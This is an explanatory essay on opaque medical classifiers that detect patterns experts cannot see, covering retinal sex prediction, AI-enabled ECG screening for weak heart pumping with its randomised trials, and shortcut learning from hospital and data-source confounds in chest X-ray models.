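# Black-Box Classifiers That Detect Patterns Humans Cannot, in Medicine and Elsewhere

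## What is a black-box classifier, and what does it mean that humans cannot detect a pattern?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or a photograph of a mole "malignant" or "benign". Programmers can write the rules by hand, but now they more often collect thousands of examples with the right answers attached and let a training procedure produce the rules. The resulting model may work very well and still be a black box, meaning that no person can follow the computation it uses to assign inputs to categories. Hospitals and researchers use such models to find disease in X-rays, rank patient files by urgency and recommend treatment.

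Some black-box classifiers correctly answer questions that specialists cannot answer from the same image. The best-known example is predicting a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors look at these photographs every working day without recognising the patient's sex. A hidden pattern is a regularity that a classifier uses and that experts do not detect by inspection. Unlike "black box", which describes a computation, the term describes the data and the people who look at it.

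### Training and testing

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, used 2,967 retinal photographs of people with diabetic eye disease, about half of them women, each labelled with the patient's sex. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, severity of disease and blood-sugar control, so that a classifier could not easily infer sex from these factors. They split the photographs into 2,071 for training, 448 for validation and 448 for testing.

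The model was a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs a probability for "female" and a probability for "male". A formula called cross-entropy then compares the output with the label. In its basic form, it gives a loss of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. The loss is about 0.1 when *p* = 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* = 0.1, so confident mistakes give the largest losses. Nobody enters a rule about blood vessels or the optic nerve. Instead, the training program calculates which small change in each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch of photographs. With batches of 128 and 102 passes through the training set, it makes roughly 1,700 rounds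 of adjustments.

A network of this size can memorise two thousand pictures, so its score on the training pile is weak evidence that it can classify new ones. The researchers compared successive versions of the model on the validation pile and kept the one that scored best. Because they chose that version for its high validation score, that score tends to overstate its accuracy. The figure worth reporting comes from the test pile, which was not used in the training or the choice. An earlier study of healthy eyes, *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023), also kept all photographs of any one patient in the same pile. Otherwise a patient's left eye could be in the training pile and the right eye in the test pile, and a model that had only memorised individuals would appear to be able to tell men from women.

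### Measures of accuracy

Researchers check a classifier against an independent source of correct answers, called the reference standard. The reference standard for sex is the patient's record, and for skin cancer it is a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a piece of the tissue.

*Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* illustrates why the independence matters. The researchers labelled 804 images of melanomas and harmless moles in two ways, by dermatologists' judgement and by biopsy. Networks trained and tested on the same kind of label scored about 75% and 74%, but accuracy fell to between 64% and 65% when they were trained on one kind and tested on the other, in both directions. A network trained on doctors' opinions reproduces those opinions, errors included, and testing it against more opinions of the same kind will not expose the errors. Biopsies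 are not always available, however. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of lung nodules, where many patients never have a biopsy and clinicians label the scans by eye. Clinicians cannot label scans this way when the pattern is one they cannot see.

A classifier's mistakes can be counted against a reference standard in several ways. The classifier's raw output is a score, and researchers choose the threshold above which a score counts as "positive". For a disease, "positive" means ill; for sex, the choice of which sex to call positive is arbitrary. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier labels positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it labels negative. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot and colleagues, 2021)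 reports a sensitivity of 88.8% and a specificity of 83.6% for a model trained on 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. A lower threshold would raise sensitivity but reduce specificity, so researchers also report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on the threshold. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. The UK Biobank model reached 0.93. The better of the two models that Delavari and colleagues trained on diabetic eyes, with far fewer photographs, reached 0.75.

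None of these numbers gives the chance that a positive result is correct, which also depends on how common the trait is. In the UK Biobank data, where the sexes are roughly balanced, 87.3% of positive results were correct. If a classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity screened for a disease that affects one person in a hundred, only about 5% of its positive results would be correct.

So far the test photographs have come from the same collection as the training photographs. External validation means testing a trained model on data from places or populations that did not supply its training data. Korot and colleagues tested their model on 252 photographs from a specialist eye hospital, and accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. It was 85.4% in healthy eyes, nearly the original level, but 69.4% in eyes with disease of the fovea (the spot of sharpest vision). Much of the loss therefore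 seems to come from the kind of patient such a hospital sees. *Tailored for Real-World* describes a larger external test of a classifier for skin-tissue slides, built on 5,070 images from one laboratory and tested on 13,537 images from three others, with scanners from three manufacturers. Accuracy was 78% over all slides, and up to 98% over those for which the system's confidence score was high.

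### Why nobody can follow the computation

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, adopt three sources of opacity distinguished by Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society. A company or state may keep an algorithm secret, a user may lack the training to read code, or the scale and methods of machine learning may make an algorithm too hard for even an expert with full access to understand. Zhang and Zhang think that better regulation and education can reduce secrecy and technical illiteracy, but they regard the opacity of scale as inherent in machine learning. The retinal classifiers are opaque in this last way, because their builders can inspect every parameter and still not understand how the classifiers work.

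The philosophical term for this condition is epistemic opacity. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every element of it that matters to justifying the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Publishing the code can remove opacity caused by secrecy, and training can remove opacity caused by technical illiteracy, but neither removes opacity caused by scale. Durán and Jongsma illustrate this by imagining that someone halts a running algorithm midway. No human could account for its state, reconstruct how it got there or predict what comes next, because human memory is too small and human calculation too slow and error-prone.

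Humphreys's definition counts a method as opaque unless we know *all* the relevant elements, so a weather simulation and a retinal classifier come out equally opaque. That seems wrong, because meteorologists at least know the physics they put into the simulation, whereas nobody gave the classifier an account of how male and female retinas differ. San Pedro therefore argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, and the philosopher Beisbart proposes grading a method by how hard it is for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This graded notion looks more useful for medicine.

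*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) follows Anders Søgaard in distinguishing two kinds of opacity by what people fail to understand. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how these data produced this model. It arises because training is sensitive to small changes in the data and even to their order. Each of those 1,700 adjustments starts from where the previous one ended, so the same data in a different order yield different parameters. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why this input produced this output. It arises because the model has more parameters than anyone can keep in mind.

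A classifier can have inference opacity without training opacity. For example, it might use a table of how often each of a million features occurs in men and in women. Anyone could recompute any entry by counting, so it is clear how the data produced the table, but nobody could survey a million entries and explain why the classifier labeled one photograph "male". Inference opacity is the problem a doctor faces with one patient's result, whereas a researcher trying to rebuild a published classifier faces training opacity.

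### Three meanings of "cannot detect"

Whether a model is opaque is a separate question from whether people can see the pattern it uses. A network's computation may be impossible to follow even though it responds to a feature any dermatologist can see. A short, readable program can count the branches of retinal blood vessels, a feature no ophthalmologist had thought to use as a sign of sex. The phrase "humans cannot detect it" is also ambiguous.

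Humans may be unable to detect a pattern only because nobody has learned to yet. Ophthalmologists, for example, have little reason to practise telling sex from a retina, because they see the patient in person. In a 2023 study, Delavari and colleagues showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of photographs, each with one male and one female retina, and asked them to pick the male. They were right 51.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing. (AUC measures accuracy at choosing within such pairs, so this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.52.) Their performance rose significantly after about 15 minutes of instruction in differences that the researchers had found with a classifier's help. When a pattern is merely unlearned, researchers can therefore check the classifier's result by teaching people the pattern and testing them on new photographs. If they succeed, the images contain a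 difference that people can describe, and doctors can debate whether it is anatomy or an artefact.

People may also be able to learn only part of the pattern. Delavari and colleagues discuss an earlier attempt by Yamashita and colleagues to distinguish the sexes using about 40 measurements from retinal photographs. The measurements that differed between the sexes gave a combined accuracy of 77.9%, which is better than chance but well below the best networks. Yamashita's group also did not correct for the false positives that can result from making 40 separate comparisons. To check how much of a classifier's advantage people can explain, researchers can put the features people can name into a simple model and compare its accuracy with the classifier's on the same photographs. Any advantage the classifier still has depends on something people have not identified, and the evidence supporting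 the named features does not extend to it.

People may also be unable to perceive the pattern, however long they practise. Suppose photographs of men's eyes were darker than those of women's eyes by a single step on a 256-step brightness scale. A program could detect the difference by averaging fifty thousand pixels, but a person could not see it. Teaching people what to look for would not help, so researchers would have to check the pattern with instruments. They could measure the brightness separately, or even it out across the images and see whether the classifier's accuracy drops. If nobody can name the feature, the only remaining check is to compare the classifier's answers with the reference standard repeatedly on fresh data.

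This claim, that people cannot perceive a pattern at all, is by far the hardest to establish. Successful training proves that people can learn a pattern, but they may fail to learn it just because the training was poor. Before the ophthalmologists were trained, their scores were equally consistent with the pattern being imperceptible and with their not having learned it yet.

### What a doctor can check by looking

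Esteva and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, trained a network on 129,450 clinical images and compared it with 21 dermatologists on biopsy-confirmed cases. It did about as well as they did. Although the network is opaque, physicians can see a mole's size, shape and colour for themselves, and Durán and Jongsma accept that physicians can in many cases verify the output of such a system. Physicians also make mistakes. In a study of 58 dermatologists described in the review *Machine Learning and Its Application in Skin Cancer*, median sensitivity was 86.6% and specificity 71.3% from magnified images alone, so the typical dermatologist missed about 13 in 100 melanomas and wrongly suspected about 29 in 100 harmless lesions. Still, a physician's opinion is independent of the program's, and a biopsy can decide when the two disagree.

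An ophthalmologist without special training cannot check a classifier's prediction of a patient's sex by looking at the retina. Only the patient's record can confirm it. For sex this does no harm, because the record nearly always exists, which makes the task convenient for research but of little use in a clinic. It becomes a problem when researchers use the same method to predict something that no record contains yet, such as a disease that will appear in ten years. The doctor then has to decide long before anyone can check the prediction against the outcome.

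This creates three problems, the first of which is reproducing results. If nobody can judge a classifier's outputs by eye, checking them depends mostly on other teams repeating the work, which has not always been possible. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) observed that nobody had yet replicated the first retinal result, an AUC of 0.97 published in 2018. Korot and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.93 in 2021. Classifiers that detect visible patterns can have the same problem. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* objects that Esteva's team released neither its training data nor its test data, so outsiders could not reproduce the result.

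Hatherley and colleagues describe a worry, which they take from Maya Krishnan, that clinicians who cannot understand how a system reached its output are not justified in accepting it and have no rational way to resolve a disagreement with it. A dermatologist who disagrees with a classifier about a mole can at least weigh its output against their own judgment, but a doctor who cannot see the pattern has no such judgment and must either accept the output because of the classifier's record or reject it. Durán and Jongsma hold that a reliable record can be enough to justify believing the output, a position they call computational reliabilism, but not enough by itself to justify acting on it.

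The remaining problem is accountability. Durán and Jongsma ask whether physicians can be responsible for diagnoses that rest on systems they cannot understand, and Zhang and Zhang list unclear responsibility after accidents among the main obstacles to trust in medical AI. People ordinarily blame a doctor for missing what a competent doctor would have noticed. If humans cannot detect the pattern, a competent doctor would have missed it too, so people must ask instead whether the decision to rely on the classifier was reasonable, and whether those who built it, tested it and brought it into the clinic are responsible.

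## Can classifiers really detect what experts cannot?

To show that a classifier detects something experts cannot, researchers need evidence that the classifier is right and that experts fail on the same data. Several of the best-known studies carefully measure the classifier's accuracy but do not test experts.

### Sex from retinal photographs

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google reported the first result in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), the preprint of a paper published in 2018. They trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC was the same for 12,026 UK Biobank volunteers, who were mostly white and mostly without diabetes, and for 999 mostly Hispanic patients of EyePACS, an American service that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. The EyePACS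 clinics also used several makes of camera, so it is hard to attribute the result to a quirk of one machine or one population. However, both organisations had also supplied training photographs, from other patients, so this was not external validation.

The networks predicted some traits better than others. Their average error for age was 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 years from guessing the average age for everyone. For smoking, the AUC was only 0.71. For body mass index, the average error was 3.29 units, hardly better than the 3.62 units from guessing the average.

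*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a model that clinicians built with Google's automated software, without writing any code. The abstract describes the UK Biobank training data as 84,743 photographs, but the paper's table gives 84,743 patients and 173,819 photographs. The external test used photographs taken with a different camera model at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Accuracy fell mostly in eyes with foveal disease and barely fell in healthy eyes, so the change of camera seems to have had little effect on accuracy.

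Korot and colleagues also ran their model on 714 UK Biobank photographs that retina specialists had rejected because the main structures were not clear enough. The model was still 77.0% accurate, compared with 86.5% on the clear photographs. The researchers suggest that it responds to slight differences in brightness that people probably cannot distinguish. If so, people could not see part of the pattern even with training. But the result would also be expected if the model relied partly on something other than anatomy.

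*Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports a lower AUC of 0.80 on a less selective collection of 135,667 photographs from the university eye clinic in Bern, which included those of poor quality and those showing any disease. Munk and colleagues then checked 260 randomly chosen predictions to see whether the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the macula (the central area of the retina) were visible. The model was right in 145 of 206 cases when they were visible and in 25 of 54 when they were not. Munk and colleagues conclude that the model can only guess without these structures. Fifty-four photographs are too few to support that conclusion, since a model that is right 55% of the time would get 25 or fewer right about one time in eight.

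A larger test suggests otherwise. Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, trained a model on photographs from a population study in Singapore and tested it on 649 photographs that did not include the optic disc. The AUC was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.73), compared with 0.87 on all test photographs. So the optic disc helps a lot, but some of the information is elsewhere. On all test photographs, the AUC was lower in people over 65 than in younger people. Munk and colleagues also found a decline after 60.

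Delavari and colleagues' 2025 study of diabetic eye disease was the smallest of these studies and matched the men and women most carefully. They started from two existing networks. The one trained on everyday images reached an AUC of 0.72, and the one trained to predict sex from healthy retinas reached 0.75.

| Study | Training photographs | People photographed | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 | British volunteers and American diabetic patients | 0.97 |
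| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | British volunteers | 0.93 |
| Betzler and colleagues | 137,511 | Singapore residents aged 40 and over | 0.87 |
| Munk and colleagues | 102,720 | Eye-clinic patients in Bern | 0.80 |
| Delavari and colleagues, 2023 | 3,306 | People with healthy eyes | 0.73 |
| Delavari and colleagues, 2025 | 2,071 | People with diabetic eye disease | 0.75 |

All six figures are well above 0.5, and they come from different countries, cameras and research groups. I would be surprised if they were all flukes.

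There is much less evidence about how well people do this task. Poplin and colleagues compared their networks with chance, not with ophthalmologists. Korot and colleagues state that retina specialists cannot readily do the task, but they did not test any. The direct evidence comes from the 2023 experiment by Delavari and colleagues, in which 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance at picking the male retina from a pair, and no better than 31 people with no expertise.

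That comparison fairly measures what ophthalmologists can do now, because their score, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.52, comes from the same study as the network's 0.73. It is a less fair measure of what people could do with training, because the network had trained on thousands of labelled photographs and the ophthalmologists on none. The ophthalmologists improved after a short lesson, which confirms that some of the difference came from their lack of training. Nobody has reported a comparison between trained people and a network as accurate as Google's.

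### How invisible cues add up to a strong signal

A calculation shows how a photograph can contain enough information to identify a person's sex almost perfectly even though experts see no sign of it.

Suppose that some measurement of the retina, such as the width of one small vessel, is slightly larger in men on average. Assume that it follows a bell curve in each sex, with the same spread, and that the two averages are *d* standard deviations apart. Now pick a man and a woman at random. The difference between their measurements has an average of *d* and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two measurements add. The probability that the man has the larger value is therefore

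AUC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If *d* = 0.2, the AUC is Φ(0.14), or about 0.56. Someone who used this cue alone would choose correctly 56 times in 100. They would need to score roughly 300 pairs before they could tell the cue from a coin toss, and no ophthalmologist keeps that kind of tally for one vessel.

Now suppose a program adds up 100 cues of this strength, all independent of one another within each sex. The gap between the male and female averages becomes 100 × 0.2 = 20. The spread within each sex grows only by a factor of √100 = 10, because random variations partly cancel. The two groups are now 20/10 = 2.0 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of Φ(1.41), or about 0.92, even though each cue is as faint as before. An AUC of 0.97 would take about 177 such cues.

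This example assumes that the cues are independent, but vessels in the same eye share a blood supply and a camera flash, so their measurements tend to vary together. If every pair of cues had a correlation of just 0.1, adding up all 100 would give an AUC of only about 0.67, and adding thousands more of the same kind would barely improve it. A very accurate classifier therefore needs many reasonably unrelated cues, or at least a few stronger ones.

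In the Singapore data, Betzler and colleagues had about ten photographs from each examination. Their AUC was 0.87 for single photographs and 0.94 for individuals. By the formula above, which converts AUCs into separations, about two independent photographs would produce the same improvement, so the other eight mostly repeat the same information. The Bern study has a similar result for optical coherence tomography, which uses light to record cross-sections of the retina. Munk and colleagues got an AUC of 0.84 from one cross-section and 0.90 from a stack of 49. Fewer than two independent cross-sections would produce that improvement.

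The same arithmetic helps readers judge whether matching has removed an easy clue. In the 2025 study of diabetic eyes, the women were still slightly older than the men, by 0.16 standard deviations. A network that read age perfectly but detected nothing else would get an AUC of about 0.55 from that difference, so age alone cannot account for the AUC of 0.75.

So far I have assumed that the program knows which measurements matter. In practice it has to find out from the training photographs. Suppose the 100 useful cues sit among 10,000 measurements that have nothing to do with sex, and that the program weights each measurement by the difference it observes between men and women. By chance, the useless measurements will also differ a little in any finite set of photographs, so they get some weight and add noise to the total. With *N* training photographs, half of each sex, the separation is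 approximately

100*d*² / √(100*d*² + 10,100 × 4/*N*).

With *d* = 0.2, this gives an AUC of about 0.72 for 2,000 photographs and about 0.92 for 170,000. These are close to the figures in the table, though partly by luck, since I chose the number of useless measurements and a neural network does not work from a fixed list. Very faint cues need a lot of data, but accuracy also depends on other factors. The Bern network trained on over 100,000 photographs and still reached only 0.80, probably because many of them showed diseased eyes or unusual views.

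The calculation cannot show whether real retinas contain a hundred faint cues or three fairly strong ones that nobody has named. It only removes the objection that a pattern must be visible somewhere if a machine can use it.

### From curiosity to medical test

Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict who would have a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, within five years. Its AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for a standard European risk calculator and 0.66 for the patient's age alone. Since the photographs reveal age to within a few years, the network may have been predicting these events largely by estimating age. It is hard to tell with only 150 events in the test group.

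*Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* describes a clearer case. The researchers trained a network to estimate testosterone from retinal photographs, then trained separate networks on men only and on women only. They concluded that the original network was really predicting sex. It had found a hidden pattern, but one that only gave doctors information already in the patient's file.

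Results like these can also depend heavily on who the patients are. *AI model of retinal age can predict clinical aging* (HealthDay, 2026), a medical news report, describes a Japanese model that estimated age with an average error of 2.78 years in its own validation data. The error was 3.39 years in one outside group and 8.63 years in a second, much larger group of 4,992 eyes.

Detecting weak heart pumping from an electrocardiogram (ECG) is a better candidate for a hidden pattern that helps patients. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It is cheap, and doctors use it mainly to find rhythm disturbances and signs of a heart attack. Pumping strength is a mechanical property, which doctors measure as the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves with each beat. The usual reference standard is an echocardiogram, an ultrasound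 scan of the heart. A person can have a low ejection fraction for a long time without symptoms, and treatment helps, so a cheap way to choose whom to scan would be valuable.

In *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019) paired ECGs with echocardiograms from 44,959 Mayo Clinic patients. They trained a network to recognise an ejection fraction of 35% or less from the ECG alone. In a separate set of 52,870 patients, the network had an AUC of 0.93, a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%.

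Among patients whose echocardiogram showed no heart weakness, those whose ECG the network had flagged as positive were about four times as likely to develop it later. Some of the false positives may therefore have been early warnings, or the network may pick out people who are at higher risk for ordinary reasons, such as age.

A classifier could plausibly detect what experts cannot by combining many faint cues. *Application of artificial intelligence to the electrocardiogram* argues that many biological processes each slightly affect the electrical behaviour of heart muscle cells, producing several subtle changes in the ECG at once. It also reports an AUC of 0.97 for telling a person's sex from an ECG.

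This signal also seems to carry over to new hospitals better than the retinal one. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* reports an AUC of 0.92 for finished software tested on 13,960 patients from four sites across the United States. Only 30.5% of the patients with a positive result had a low ejection fraction, compared with 1.6% of those with a negative result. All the patients had had an echocardiogram within 30 days of their ECG, usually because a doctor had some reason to order one, so the condition was more common among them, at 7.9%, than in the general population, where Attia and colleagues estimate that 3 to 6% have symptomless weakness. At 3%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 14% of positive results would be correct.

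Later models extend the idea to other heart conditions, with lower accuracy. HealthDay's *AI Can Accurately Detect Left Ventricular Dysfunction From Electrocardiograms* (2026) describes a model that Ibrahim Karabayir and colleagues validated on ECGs from 165,243 patients. The AUC was 0.90 for an ejection fraction below 40%, 0.81 for one between 40% and 50%, and 0.80 for heart failure in which the ejection fraction stays normal. EchoNext looks for structural heart disease in general, including faulty valves, and was trained on over a million pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* reports that EchoNext had an AUC of 0.852 within the original hospital group.

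None of these figures measures how well a cardiologist reads the same traces. They compare the software with echocardiograms, which is the right way to test its accuracy but doesn't show how much an expert could have seen. In Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Công cụ AI "siêu phàm" phát hiện bệnh tim*, a Vietnamese newspaper's account of a story in The Guardian, a researcher at Imperial College London nevertheless calls his team's ECG tool superhuman. Among 67,000 American patients, the tool reportedly identified up to 81% of those with heart failure and up to 90% of those with valve disease, but the article gives no specificity and no score for human readers. Without the specificity, even the accuracy is unclear, because a tool that flagged everyone would identify 100% of the patients with disease.

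### What happened when doctors used the results

All of this evidence is retrospective, meaning that researchers ran a model on stored records for which they already had the answer. A model can do well on such a test and still not help patients, because doctors may ignore its results or may already suspect the condition in the people it flags. To find out whether a model helps, researchers have to give its results to some doctors and not to others, then compare what happens to their patients.

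In the EAGLE trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, Yao and colleagues (2021) randomised 120 primary care teams rather than individual patients, so that doctors in the comparison group would never see the software's results. The trial covered 22,641 adults with no earlier diagnosis of heart failure who were having an ECG anyway. Within 90 days, doctors newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 2.1% of patients whose teams had access to the results and 1.6% of those receiving usual care.

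The difference is about one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. Most of it came from the 6% of patients whose ECG the software classed as positive. Doctors who saw this result diagnosed a weak heart in 19.5% of them, compared with 14.5% for doctors who did not see it. The doctors without the result therefore found about three-quarters as many cases in this group. The ECG may not have shown them that the heart was weak, but symptoms, medical history or another test often did.

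Doctors who saw the software's results probably found more cases because they scanned more of the flagged patients. Of the patients with positive results, 49.6% had an echocardiogram when the doctor knew the result and 38.1% when the doctor did not. If each diagnosis came from one of those scans, about 39% of the scans showed a low ejection fraction in the first group and 38% in the second.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial with 13,631 inpatients at a Taiwanese hospital, all treated by doctors who were not cardiologists. The researchers used medical record numbers to assign patients to an intervention or control group. If the software classified a patient in the intervention group as high-risk, the doctor saw an alert on screen. Within 30 days, 1.5% of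 the intervention group had a new diagnosis, compared with 1.1% of the control group.

Here doctors who received alerts found more cases with fewer scans. They scanned 231 of their 629 high-risk patients and found 79 cases, while doctors in the comparison group scanned 248 of 583 and found 50. Perhaps the alerts helped them choose which high-risk patients to scan. They did consult cardiologists more often, for 29.3% of high-risk patients against 23.5%, but Tsai and colleagues added that analysis after looking at the data, so I would not put much weight on it.

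The Taiwanese researchers also found that 4.3% of patients in the alert group and 4.5% in the comparison group had died after 30 days, which was not a statistically significant difference. A month is too short to expect much from treating a condition that develops over years. Still, an extra diagnosis is valuable only if it leads to treatment that helps, and this trial did not show that the extra diagnoses led to such treatment.

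In *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) combined these two trials with a third, from Nigeria. They estimate that access to the software raises the rate of new diagnoses by 36% (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%), and that doctors would have to screen about 204 people to find one additional case. For these estimates, they counted the American trial as 12,216 patients instead of 22,641, because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble one another and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated people.

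The Nigerian trial is the least fair of the three comparisons. It enrolled pregnant women and women who had recently given birth, and its protocol required an echocardiogram at the start for everyone in the intervention group. The other group got usual care, so the intervention group would probably have had more diagnoses even if the software were useless. The intervention also included a digital stethoscope, so its effect can't be attributed to the ECG software alone.

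Ahmed and colleagues rate the certainty of the combined evidence as high in their text but low in their table. The table's rating is lower because the doctors knew which group they were in and because the trials used different definitions and follow-up periods. The lower rating seems right to me. Although the diagnosis is objective, ordering a scan is a matter of judgment, and doctors who know that researchers are watching may order more scans. Two further trials had not reported results when the reviewers updated their search in September 2026.

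These trials compare doctors who have the software with doctors who do not. That is the fair comparison for a hospital deciding whether to buy it, but it does not test whether the pattern is beyond human ability, since the doctors were mostly generalists and nobody asked them to estimate an ejection fraction from the trace. Tsai and colleagues give the limited ECG skills of general practitioners as a reason for using the software. Some of the benefit could come from features that a good cardiologist would have noticed.

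### Finding cancer on earlier scans

Finding a cancer before a radiologist can see it would be even more valuable, but here researchers can especially easily set up an unfair comparison. For example, they might collect CT scans of people who later developed pancreatic cancer, choosing only scans that radiologists had reported as normal, then add scans of healthy people and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. This selection guarantees that the radiologists missed every cancer in the collection, so any classifier that finds a few will appear to be better than the radiologists.

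A fairer test would give other radiologists the same mixture of scans, without the original reports, and tell them to look for early signs of pancreatic cancer, because the radiologist who first read a scan may have been looking for something else, such as a kidney stone. The test should also compare the classifier and the radiologists at the same rate of false alarms, since radiologists could find more early cancers if they were willing to send more healthy people for further tests.

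Even a classifier that won this contest might not be useful. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and that one in a thousand of the people scanned has an early cancer. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. If the radiologist sees nothing on the scan, doctors would have to follow up each alarm with other tests, or repeat the scan months later to see if anything has appeared. A prospective trial would have to show that this finds tumours early enough for treatment to work better, and that the benefit outweighs the harm to people who had false alarms.

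## How can a real signal be told from an accident of the data?

Even a fair comparison between a classifier and radiologists would only measure how often each is right. A classifier can be right for reasons unrelated to the patient's body, such as the make of the scanner, and its accuracy may then disappear at another hospital. Experts who can see the pattern the classifier uses have a good chance of noticing this. When experts cannot see the pattern, researchers have to test for the problem indirectly, by changing the data and measuring how the classifier's accuracy changes.

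### How training produces shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no stable link to the condition of interest. Training rewards any feature that lowers the loss, whether it comes from the lungs, the scanner or the hospital.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays also used a looser standard, counting an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia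 as a possibility.

Suppose a model ignores the lungs and gives every X-ray from Mount Sinai and the NIH a 10.3% probability of pneumonia, the overall rate. Its average cross-entropy loss is about 0.33. If it instead gives 34.2% to every Mount Sinai X-ray and 1.2% to every NIH X-ray, the loss falls to about 0.22. Training will therefore favour features that reveal the hospital.

Sorting the X-rays by hospital also produces a high AUC. About 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of those without it. When a score has just two values, the AUC is (1 + *a* − *b*)/2, where *a* and *b* are the shares of positive and negative cases that get the higher value. Sorting by hospital should therefore give (1 + 0.92 − 0.20)/2 = 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

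A network that Zech and colleagues trained to tell hospitals apart correctly identified the hospital for over 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It did not need the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left or right, which differ in style between hospitals. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

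A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone. Networks trained on just one hospital's X-rays did about as well at that hospital, with AUCs of 0.802 and 0.750, so most of the apparent benefit of combining the data came from telling the hospitals apart. On X-rays from Indiana, the combined network did no worse than the single-hospital networks, but its AUC was only 0.815, so 0.931 was a very misleading estimate of how well it would work elsewhere.

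Zech and colleagues then built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of those cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
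| 5% | 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on hospitals they had trained on. They also seem to have done worse in Indiana as this link grew stronger, but that is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals overlap.

Training and using a network at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency department X-rays from ward X-rays with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital had stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers discovered this only by going through the images by hand.

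### Shortcuts that survive a change of hospital

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could diagnose the disease from chest X-rays. Many of the groups had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this design with 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The resulting networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

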